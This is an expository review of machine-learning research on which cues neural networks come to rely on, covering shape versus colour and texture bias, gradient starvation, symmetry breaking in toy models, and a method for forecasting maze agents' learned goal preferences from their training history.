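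A cue's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training produces a network that uses that cue. To estimate the size of each basin, they first trained networks on the whole grid with labels that followed only one cue. They then shifted the networks' weights by random amounts and trained them again. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts. Networks that had used another cue moved towards colour as the shifts grew, and orientation had the smallest basin. The seed sets the starting point, so if nearly all starting points lie in colour's basin, changing the seed won't change which cue the network uses.

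They explain the larger basins by simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Earlier theoretical work had proposed that if one picks a network's weights at random, the probability *p*(*f*) of getting a function *f* is bounded roughly by

*p*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

where K(*f*) is the function's complexity and *a* and *b* are constants, with *a* positive. Each additional unit of complexity lowers the ceiling by the same factor, so complicated functions should be very rare among random networks.

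No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers instead looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn the labels for each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet preferred the cues in the same order. The basins matched this order less exactly, since shape had a larger basin than size.

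The parameter count is useful because it gives a prediction before anyone runs a conflict test. But it measures simplicity for one family of networks, and that measure is only loosely linked to training. The inequality sets only an upper limit on how common a function can be, so a simple function can still be rare. It also applies to weights picked at random, whereas training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss.

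A rival explanation is that networks first learn whatever varies most in the raw images. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a 2026 paper, supports this with handwritten digits coloured red or green, where colour matched the label 90% of the time and accounted for about 25% of the pixel variance. For bright shapes on a plain background, both explanations predict that the network will rely on colour rather than shape.

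*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment in which each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each object helped to predict the label. Both cues were colours, so they differed mainly in the size of the object that carried them. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This is hard to describe as a preference for a simpler rule, so simplicity is probably only part of what makes a cue easy to learn.

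### Why ImageNet networks favoured shape

Hermann and colleagues distinguish how reliably a cue indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). The two constructed datasets made colour and shape equally predictive, so availability determined which cue the networks used, and colour is highly available. In ImageNet, the cues differ in both predictivity and availability. Cars and cups come in many colours but keep their general shape, so a network that relied mainly on colour would make many mistakes. Ritter and colleagues attribute the shape bias partly to how people label natural images, and they warn against using shape-biased networks to tell fruits apart, where colour often matters more.

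The useful cue also depends on what the images show. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from test images and measured how much accuracy the networks lost. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those trained on medical images relied most on colour. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

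Networks can favour a less predictive feature if it is easier to extract, but only up to a point. In another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, small networks could use an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, or a hard one that required combining two inputs. The hard feature was right 90% of the time. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time, but they used the hard one when the easy one was barely informative. Colour in ImageNet is presumably closer to the barely informative case.

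How much easier one cue is to use than the other may also explain why the seed matters in some experiments and not in others. In the diagonal data, colour needed about a fifteenth of the parameters that shape did, and ten initializations gave the same result. For the maze agents trained on a yellow line, the red and green colour channels were presumably about equally easy to use, and the result varied with the seed. The networks and tasks were very different, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would start with a diagonal dataset, make the harder cue gradually easier, and count how many seeds switch to it at each step.

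### What the test images emphasise

The cue a network appears to rely on can depend on the test images. In the 2017 results, the average shape bias of the 15 networks differed by 0.33 between the two sets of triples, almost seven times the standard deviation between seeds on the laboratory set.

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, an image-editing method, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified such an image as an elephant, while people answered "cat". Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks have a texture bias. This seemed to conflict with the earlier finding of a shape bias, but that finding was about shape against colour.

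Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, noticed that the texture in these images covers the background as well as the object. They faded the background to white in steps and tested the same trained networks at each step, using image triples like those from child psychology. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of cases on the original images and in slightly more than half on a fully white background. For vision transformers, the share rose to between 70% and 80%.

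The measured preference for shape also depended on the objects' size and position and on the scoring method. When the researchers shrank the objects to a fifth of their size, all the networks chose shape at least 90% of the time, perhaps because less of the texture was visible. The ResNet-50 that scored 2% on the original images had scored about 20% in the 2019 study, which counted the network's class labels instead of comparing internal activity. Even untrained ResNet-50s favoured shape when the matching shapes lay in exactly the same place. Their preference fell to about chance with new shapes at random positions, so some of the apparent preference may have come from overlapping pixels.

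Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a more basic problem with the 2019 images. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet label, they identified the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, and most answers matched neither. The usual score leaves out those answers and divides the number of shape answers by the total of shape and texture answers, so a network that gets 8% for shape and 2% for texture gets the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. The maze study measured capability separately from preference for a similar reason. With a new set of clearer images, Kim and colleagues raised recognition to 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

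Tests that remove cues instead of setting them against each other still depend on the images used. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the two operations may not do equal damage. They estimated how much information about the category each image change removed, then compared blurring with a smooth distortion of shape when both removed the same amount. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

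Jiang and colleagues also distinguish reliance on a feature from preference for it. A network can need shape to recognize ordinary photographs and still classify by texture when shape and texture conflict.

### Recent studies with more than one seed

Few cue-conflict studies from 2025 and 2026 report results for individual seeds. The most informative is *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which laid a texture over small photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. For each level, the study trained two kinds of convolutional network with three seeds each. When the texture always matched, the networks followed it on 100.0% of the conflict images on average, so no seed can have differed noticeably. This agrees with the diagonal data, in which every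 network followed colour.

When the texture matched only half the time, the average was 55.8%. All six networks may have followed the texture about half the time, or some may have nearly always followed it while others rarely did. Park and colleagues report averages over the two network types and the seeds, which can't distinguish these possibilities. One would most expect seeds to disagree in intermediate cases like this one.

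Other recent work provides even less evidence about seeds. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, also from 2026, uses two seeds to compute the error bands on its shape-bias curves. Kim and colleagues compared existing pretrained networks rather than several runs of one training recipe. So the 15 Inception networks from 2017 are still the best evidence on how much the seed changes shape bias in networks trained on ImageNet, although that study compared shape with colour, not texture.

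The lack of repeated runs also makes small differences between architectures hard to interpret. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports shape-bias scores for pretrained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture. The scores range from 0.105 for VGG11 to 0.430 for ResNeXt101, a gap that is unlikely to come from the seed alone. But the scores for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 differ by only 0.013, about a quarter of the standard deviation between the Inception seeds on the laboratory triples. The two tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but retraining either ResNet with a new seed might well reverse their order.

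## Why one feature wins and the others stop developing

In many of the experiments above, two cues predicted the label equally well, and the network relied almost entirely on one when it could have given some weight to both. Networks trained on the diagonal images relied on colour from every starting point, while maze agents trained on a yellow line differed in which colour channel they seemed to use.

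Two mechanisms help to explain the difference. In gradient starvation, a stronger feature holds back a weaker one, and this usually happens with every seed. In symmetry breaking, two features start out almost equal, and a small difference in the initial weights grows until one of them dominates. (Theorists usually speak of features rather than cues, meaning any property of the input that a network responds to.)

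### How a learned feature removes the gradient

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy. Let *m* be the network's output for an example, signed so that a positive number means a correct answer. The loss on that example is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), and the example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^*m*). When the network gives both classes equal probability, *m* is 0 and this factor is 0.5. When *m* is 5, the factor is below 0.007, about 75 times smaller. The factor shrinks no matter which feature raised *m*, so once one feature classifies an example well, that example contributes almost nothing to the learning of any other.

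Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction *f* also contains a second. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so both are completely reliable. Suppose training stops as soon as the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under mild assumptions about the starting weights, its confidence in an example that contains only the second feature is then at most

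1 / (1 + exp(−*f* log((1 − δ)/δ)))

If the second feature occurs in one example in ten and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%. In an experiment, the same researchers trained a network on brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. The network classified new altered photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right, which is worse than guessing.

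Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) showed this effect in *Gradient Starvation* by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane, arranged as interlocking crescents. At first no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes. After this change, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. The vertical coordinate was still informative, but the horizontal one was enough to bring the loss close to zero. Longer training, a different optimizer, a different architecture and several common forms of regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

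### What the theorem covers

Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that starvation occurs under simplified conditions. They consider a very wide network, whose weights move so little during training that its output is nearly a linear function of them:

ŷ = Φ₀θ

Here θ contains the weights, measured from their starting values, and Φ₀ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight at the start of training. Multiplying each row of Φ₀ by the example's label (+1 or −1) gives a matrix with singular value decomposition USVᵀ. A feature is a direction in the space of weights. The strength of feature *j* is *s_j*, its singular value in S, and the *j*th column of U gives the amount of that feature in each example. The network's response to the feature at the end of training is *z_j**. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2.

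Their Theorem 2 concerns two features whose matrix U has the rows (√(1 − δ²), −δ) and (δ, √(1 − δ²)), where δ is now a small positive number that couples the features. If *s*₁² > *s*₂², then

d*z*₂* / d(*s*₁²) < 0

This happens because the second example, represented by the second row of U, depends mainly on feature 2 but also contains a little of feature 1. As feature 1 gets stronger, it contributes more to classifying that example, so less gradient remains for feature 2. If δ were 0, each feature would have its own examples and neither would affect the other. The proof also assumes a cross-entropy loss with a small amount of weight decay.

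The theorem therefore describes a stronger feature suppressing a weaker one. It doesn't explain why two seeds would lead to different features when both are equally strong, and in its setting the seed has almost no effect on the outcome. When the output is linear in the weights, cross-entropy with weight decay has exactly one minimum, like the penalized polynomial described earlier, so training ends in the same place wherever it starts. In the limit of infinite width, the strengths and couplings are also the same for every seed. The 2018 bound doesn't explain this difference either. If both features occur in every example, *f* is 1 and the limit becomes 1 − δ, so the bound allows the network to learn both.

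### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues used their analysis to design a remedy called spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay, which penalizes large weights, with a penalty on large outputs:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−*m*)) + (λ/2) Σ ŷ²

Under weight decay, the network can become confident with the smallest weights by relying on the strongest feature. Under the new penalty, every example has the same best level of confidence, and exceeding it raises the loss. In the linear analysis, the pull α of each example changes at a rate proportional to log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ. This rate doesn't depend on feature strengths or other examples, so a strong feature in one example no longer affects what the network learns from another.

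They tested spectral decoupling on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points over ten runs. All the runs evidently relied on colour, as expected when one feature is much stronger than the others. Spectral decoupling raised the accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% reached by a network trained on grey images.

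The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. On coloured images with no digit, the networks trained with and without the method both followed colour and were right only 9.4% of the time. But the network trained with it was less confident about colour and had also learned the shapes of the digits, which outweighed colour when both were present. The researchers chose the method's settings using the test images, which isn't possible for someone who doesn't yet know how the cues will conflict.

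### Two equal features in a toy model

A toy model with only two adjustable numbers can illustrate a choice between equal features, though the networks in the experiments were all more complex.

The output is *w*₁ + *w*₂, where each *w* is the contribution of one feature, and the target is 1. Both features are present in every training example, so any pair of contributions that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, including 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and a half each. In a network with three layers, each layer multiplies a feature's signal by one weight. If those three weights all equal *u*, the feature's contribution is *w* = *u*³.

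Let the loss be half the squared error, and let *r* = 1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂ be the error that remains. With very small steps, gradient descent changes each *u* at the rate

d*u*/d*t* = 3*u*²*r*

The factor *u*² means that the feature with the larger *u* learns faster. Dividing by *u*² gives a simpler form:

d(1/*u*)/d*t* = −3*r*

The right-hand side is the same for both features, so 1/*u*₁ and 1/*u*₂ fall at the same rate and the difference between them stays constant. Suppose *u*₁ starts at 0.10 and *u*₂ at 0.09. Their reciprocals are 10 and 11.11, a difference of 1.11. Training ends when the contributions add up to 1, and by then the reciprocals have fallen to about 1.04 and 2.15. The first feature then contributes 0.90 and the second 0.10. The slight head start becomes a ninefold advantage because the fixed difference of 1.11 matters more as the reciprocals shrink. If another seed swaps the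 two starting values, the second feature wins instead.

The number of layers affects how the two contributions grow. With one layer (*w* = *u*), both grow at the same rate, so their difference stays the same. With two layers (*w* = *u*²), both grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays the same. The last column of the table shows the result when the second feature is 20% stronger, so that the output is *w*₁ + 1.2*w*₂.

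| Layers | What training leaves unchanged when the features are equal | Final contributions, equal features | Final contributions, second feature 20% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | *w*₁ − *w*₂ | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.42 and 0.58 |
| Two | *w*₁ / *w*₂ | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.34 and 0.66 |
| Three | 1/*u*₁ − 1/*u*₂ | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

These growth rates agree with earlier theory. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that, for a classifier with N layers and suitable starting weights, the output grows at a rate proportional to its own size raised to the power 2 − 2/N, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes confident. The power is 0 for one layer, 1 for two and 4/3 for three. The larger contribution grows by a greater percentage only when the power is above 1, so in the toy model a small relative lead widens only when there are more than two layers.

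The scale of the starting weights also matters, even when the ratio between them stays the same. If both starting values are ten times smaller, 0.010 and 0.009, the first feature ends up with more than 99.9% of the output. If they are five times larger, 0.50 and 0.45, the split is only 0.63 to 0.37.

Physicists call this kind of process symmetry breaking. Swapping the two features leaves the toy model unchanged, and if they started at exactly the same value, they would stay equal and contribute half each. But any difference between them, however small, grows. In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that much of learning works this way. Real networks have many such symmetries, since swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections doesn't change the output, and small random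 weights start a network close to a symmetric state. In one of the paper's experiments, the loss fell quickly during the same periods in which neurons that had started out nearly identical became less alike.

### When strength outweighs the starting point

In the last column of the table, the second feature wins despite its worse start. With three layers, 1/*u*₂ now falls 1.2 times as fast as 1/*u*₁, which more than makes up for having further to fall. The second feature would need to be about 12% stronger than the first to tie. When the starting values are small, the feature with the larger product of strength and starting value wins.

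To estimate how often the seed would matter, suppose each seed in the toy model draws both starting values uniformly at random between 0.05 and 0.15. If the features are equally strong, each wins half the time. If one is 20% stronger, the weaker one still wins with about 35% of seeds. That falls to about 8% if one is twice as strong, and to less than 1% if it is three times as strong. A different range of starting values would change these percentages, but the seed would still decide the winner mainly when the features are close in strength.

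This fits the contrast between the diagonal images and the maze agents, but nobody has measured the strength of those cues in a form that such a model could use. A cue that needs a fifteenth of the parameters isn't necessarily fifteen times as strong.

The toy model also suggests a limit to spectral decoupling, which penalizes the output. The penalty lowers the total at which training stops but doesn't change 1/*u*₁ − 1/*u*₂, so the same feature wins. Spectral decoupling helps when examples differ in which features they contain, but they hardly differ in mazes where the goal is always a yellow line.

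### Recent theory of competing features

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) came close to a theory of how the seed determines which cues a network learns. They studied networks that receive two types of input, such as pictures and text, and proved for a simplified case that joint training learns only those that happen to correlate more with the random initial weights. In an experiment on classifying products, the image half of a jointly trained network scored zero on some classes that an image-only network could partly recognize. This shows that one type of input can crowd out another in practice, but not that the seed determines which one is learned.

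The closest match to the toy model is a theorem about attention heads, the components that language models use to move information between words. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) analysed a small attention model with three heads, each of which could carry any of three features. A head's contribution to a feature is *o* × *v* × tanh(*q* × *k*), where all four letters are trainable weights. When the weights are small, this is nearly the product of all four, so it behaves like the toy model with four layers. If the typical size α of the initial weights is small enough, one head takes over each feature, and every head is equally likely to do so. The other heads' weights remain of order α, and their contributions remain of order α⁴.

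In that model the heads compete to carry the same feature, so the seed changes the network's internal arrangement but not its output. Removing a head makes the difference visible. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on two tasks that need different amounts of one shared feature, which forces a compromise. With probability 4/9, the head that carries the shared feature carries neither of the other two features, and removing it improves one task and harms the other. They also found that removing up to three heads from real language models could improve a specific skill. In one model, arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. But they don't claim that the theorem explains these gains.

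The balance between a neuron's input and output weights can also decide which neuron takes over a feature. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) started eight neurons with identical features and identical contributions to the output. Each contribution depends on an input weight multiplied by an output weight, so doubling the first and halving the second doesn't change what the network computes. When every neuron had the same balance between the two, all eight learned the target feature and shared it equally. When one neuron had a larger output weight relative to its input weight than the others did, it took over the feature and the other neurons' contributions fell to zero. Both networks ended with the same predictions. A rule based only on how strongly each feature registers at the start, like the one for the toy model, would not predict this effect.

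The theorem about attention heads, and the toy model when its starting values are small, describe parts that hardly affect one another at first. Most networks start with larger weights, so their parts interact from the first step. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, analysed two-layer networks with standard starting weights. They reduced the competition between two parts of such a network, *p* and *q*, to a pair of equations:

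d*p*/d*t* = *p*(−λ + A(1 − *p* − B*q*) + κ(1 − *p*))

d*q*/d*t* = *q*(−λ + A(1 − *p* − B*q*))

Both parts share a growth term that shrinks as the network fits the target. A and B are positive constants, λ is the weight decay, and κ is an extra advantage for *p*, the direction that better matches the target. The ratio *q*/*p* falls at the relative rate κ(1 − *p*). If κ were 0, the ratio would keep its starting value, as in the two-layer toy model. If κ is positive, *p* wins from any starting point. *q* also shrinks as *p* grows, whereas the losing feature in the toy model only stops growing. Weight decay speeds this up because it keeps *p* below 1, which preserves the advantage of *p*.

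In the full analysis by Zhou and colleagues, almost every random start leads the network to learn the same parts of the target in the same order, though the neurons that carry them vary. This agrees with the toy model, where strength decides which feature wins when the features are unequal. *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA*, a 2026 analysis of a method for separating mixed signals, derives a line in the space of starting values that determines which of two components wins. The toy model has a similar boundary at *u*₁ = *u*₂ when its features are equally strong.

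### How far the results reach

A large network contains many separate competitions between features, and their outcomes can average out. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 512 neurons to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 23. Each neuron came to respond to one of 11 frequencies, and they proved that, for small initial weights, the neuron's starting values determine which one. But all 11 frequencies were represented across the network, and it solved the task in the same general way. A new seed would therefore change what a given neuron does without necessarily changing the model's behaviour. A seed can change which cue a model follows only if chance differences favour the same cue across much of the network, or if a few early winners remove the error before the rest can learn.

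Some evidence suggests that this happens in networks of realistic size. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) trained ten ResNet-34 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the networks had an average accuracy of 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%, so the networks must have made different mistakes. Training ten networks together as one model, with their outputs summed, gave only 68.9%, so the improvement did not come from the greater total size.

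Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gain from averaging networks to images that offer several usable features per class, since each network learns only some of them. They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting. Averaging didn't help networks trained on artificial data without such structure, even though their accuracies varied more. The experiment doesn't identify the features, so it can't show whether, for example, one seed led a network to rely on colour and another seed led to reliance on shape.

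Another limit of the toy model is that it uses plain gradient descent, in which a larger *u* receives larger steps. Adam, a very common alternative, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which makes the steps more nearly equal. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ always moved at the same speed, starting values of 0.10 and 0.09 would lead to contributions of about 0.51 and 0.49, with no clear winner. But switching to Adam did not prevent starvation in the crescents experiment, so the two mechanisms may respond differently to the optimizer. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) studies how simple shortcuts compete with more complex rules under several optimizers, and treats some of its results as specific to the optimizer.

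None of these theories covers reinforcement learning, where an agent gets little signal until it happens to reach a reward. If an early success depended on the green channel, that channel could gain a lead unrelated to its initial weights. An agent trained in two stages can also start the second with one cue far ahead. In both cases, the relevant starting values are those when the cues begin to compete, and earlier training may have shaped them more than the seed did.

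## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

If an agent's earlier training shapes its later preferences in a regular way, someone who knows its training history could predict, before testing the agent, which objects it will pursue. Brown and Young, whose maze agents mostly followed shape rather than colour, built a method for making such predictions. Their study is the strongest evidence so far that learned preferences are predictable. However, the method makes one prediction per training recipe and does not take the seed into account.

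### One goal, then another

In Brown and Young's 8 by 8 mazes, each cell became a wall with probability 0.2, and the researchers discarded any maze where walls cut off an open cell. The agent's network had 4.8 million weights. Each goal was black, red or blue and had one of four shapes, so there were 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on a single goal. Others trained on one goal and then a second, keeping their weights from the first stage. In some stages the maze also held a distractor, an object other than the goal.

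This produced 298 agents, with one seed per recipe. For the tests, Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that no agent had trained on. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced each pair in 100 episodes, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

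They then summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to choosing A 64% of the time. The 24 scores can replace the 276 choice rates only if the agent's preferences are coherent, because scores can't represent a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. To test this, Brown and Young computed the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding pairs where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. This method predicts an agent's choices from its other choices, so it applies only to agents that someone has already tested.

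### What the first goal leaves behind

On average, shape influenced the agents' preferences more than color did, but there were exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither earned it any reward in the second stage. To test whether this was general, Brown and Young compared recipes that differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature far more if it had been part of their first goal.

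Training on an earlier goal could also inhibit learning a later one. When both goals were red, training on a red cross in the second stage strengthened the preference for red and added much less preference for crosses than the same training would have given a new agent. An agent that already goes to red things collects the reward from the start, so it has little pressure to learn about the cross. The training curves fit this explanation. Reward often dropped when the goal changed, but in some recipes it did not, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.

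Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer surprises it. Gradient starvation is a related effect that can occur within a single stage of training.

### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. It treats an object's value to the agent as the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. An agent that meets objects A and B, with values *v*_A and *v*_B, reaches A first with probability

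e^(*v*_A) / (e^(*v*_A) + e^(*v*_B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator accounts for episodes that reach neither object. Among episodes that end at an object, A's share is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*v*_A − *v*_B))), which depends only on the difference in value.

The ten adjustable numbers form a list *w*, and a saliency matrix S converts them into values for the four colours and six shapes. If φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each it lacks, the object's value is

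*v* = φ · S*w*

In the simplest case, S is diagonal, and each feature has one saliency that determines how fast training raises its value. Off-diagonal entries let training on one feature change the value of another. In the fitted matrix, for example, training on diamonds also makes circles more attractive and rings less attractive.

The method simulates a stage of training by changing *w* in small steps that increase *p*, the probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object. It adds a bonus, weighted by a number τ, for keeping *p* away from certainty, since the goal's value would otherwise grow forever. Each step is proportional to

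(1 − τ*v*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × Sᵀφ

The first factor reaches zero when the goal's value is 1/τ, so training stops at that target value. The last factor, Sᵀφ, is the only one with a direction, and it stays the same throughout the stage. The list *w* therefore moves in a straight line until the goal has its target value. All the settings of *w* that give the goal this value form a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the line meets it at a right angle. Training is thus a projection, meaning that *w* moves to the nearest point on the hyperplane. In other words, the simulated agent learns its goal with the smallest possible change to *w*. A second stage starts from that point and projects onto the hyperplane of the second goal. (A distractor complicates this, because its features also affect the direction.)

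Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the agents' choices: 55 entries of S, the weight τ, and one starting value shared by all of *w*. They used the same numbers for all 298 agents, so the forecasts for two agents can differ only if their training histories differ.

### A red cross with a target value of 4

Suppose the target value is 4, the goal is a red cross and *w* starts at zero. If red and cross have equal saliencies of 1, their numbers in *w* rise equally until the values add up to 4, so each is worth 2. A blue cross is then worth 2 for its shape and a red diamond is worth 2 for its colour, so the forecast is a tie.

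If shape has a saliency of 2, twice that of colour, the shape number in *w* rises twice as fast as the colour number. Saliency doubles shape's advantage again when the method converts *w* into values, so shape's value is four times colour's. The cross has a value of 3.2 and red has a value of 0.8. Among episodes that end at an object, the agent should choose the blue cross over the red diamond with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2.4)), or about 92%.

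With equal saliencies, the same arithmetic reproduces persistence and inhibition.

| Training | Value of red | Value of blue | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

After training on a red diamond, a red cross is already worth 2, so the second stage needs to add only 2 more, split between red and cross. The agent ends up preferring a blue diamond to a blue cross 73% of the time, even though it trained on the red cross last. Swapping the two stages reverses this preference. When the goals share no feature, the order makes no difference in the example, and Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order either.

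### How accurate the forecasts are

Brown and Young scored the forecasts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a loss that is 0 when the forecast probabilities equal the observed rates. Assigning equal probability to the three outcomes gave an average loss of 0.368. Latent policy gradients reduced it to 0.151, and to 0.153 on recipes held out from the fitting. When the method was fitted only to single-stage agents, its loss on two-stage agents, which have more complicated recipes, was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

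The method identified the favoured object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear difference, or 79.0% when the comparison excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young measured both figures on the same agents they used for fitting, but the loss changed little on held-out recipes, which suggests that this hardly matters.

Training history improves the forecasts. On held-out recipes, a version that used only the last stage had a loss of 0.207, while one that used both stages but ignored their order had a loss of 0.155. This was almost as good as the full method, so the order accounts for little of the overall variation in preferences.

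### Two populations behind a forecast of 50%

The tie in the example could arise in two ways. If a hundred agents were trained on the red cross with different seeds, each might go to the blue cross in half of the mazes and to the red diamond in the other half. Or fifty agents might always choose the blue cross and fifty always the red diamond. The average is 50% either way, but only in the first case could a developer test one agent and learn how all of them behave. In the second, that agent would show a firm preference, and the next training run would have an even chance of producing the opposite one.

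Latent policy gradients can't distinguish these populations because every simulated agent starts from the same *w*. Even if the starting values varied slightly with the seed, projection would not amplify the differences. In this respect the method resembles the earlier one-layer toy model, whereas a real network may behave more like the three-layer version.

Brown and Young's fitted numbers also predict near-ties, such as an agent trained on a red diamond choosing a red cross over a blue diamond about 55% of the time. The one agent they trained this way had a much stronger preference for red than for diamonds. Another seed might have produced the opposite preference, or the method may underestimate how strongly such agents prefer red. A single run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

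Both kinds of population exist. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a mixture of the two when they offered their agents a red line and a green line. Small language models provide a cleaner contrast. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained them to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training questions fitted two rules. The first moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The second, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

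On sentences like this, a model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the other rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the models lacking the capacity to learn either rule systematically. Most six-layer models trained on the same data scored 100% but some scored 0%, so an average of 70% could come from either group.

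An intermediate score can also come from a model that keeps changing. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models on the same task with 50 seeds and tested them every 2,000 steps. Every run with a stable score ended at 100% or 0%, while the others swung between the two rules during training. An agent that looks indifferent at the end of training might likewise have had a firm preference a little earlier.

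### Whether many recipes can replace many seeds

Brown and Young argue that symmetries among their many goals can stand in for repeated seeds, and the argument is convincing for red and blue. Each colour uses a single channel, and random initial weights favour neither channel on average, so training an agent on a blue cross is equivalent to running the red-cross recipe a second time with the colours swapped. The fitted model also gives the two colours nearly equal strengths (how readily training on a feature raises its value), at 4.5 for red and 4.8 for blue.

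The other features have no such twins. The cross has a strength of 8.9 and the diamond 3.5, so a diamond agent can't count as another run of a cross agent. Black can't be swapped with another colour because the walls are also black. The symmetry therefore adds at most one run to a recipe, and two runs would agree half the time even if the population were evenly split. Comparing all the red agents with their blue twins could still show how often seeds disagree overall, which the average preference for each feature can't show.

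The forecasts' accuracy is better evidence that the seed had a limited effect. If an agent always goes to one of two objects that the method rates as equal, the loss for that pair is at least 0.69, more than four times the average. Firm preferences that the method misses must therefore be fairly uncommon across the 276 pairs. They could still be common among pairs it rates as nearly equal, where one would expect the seed to matter.

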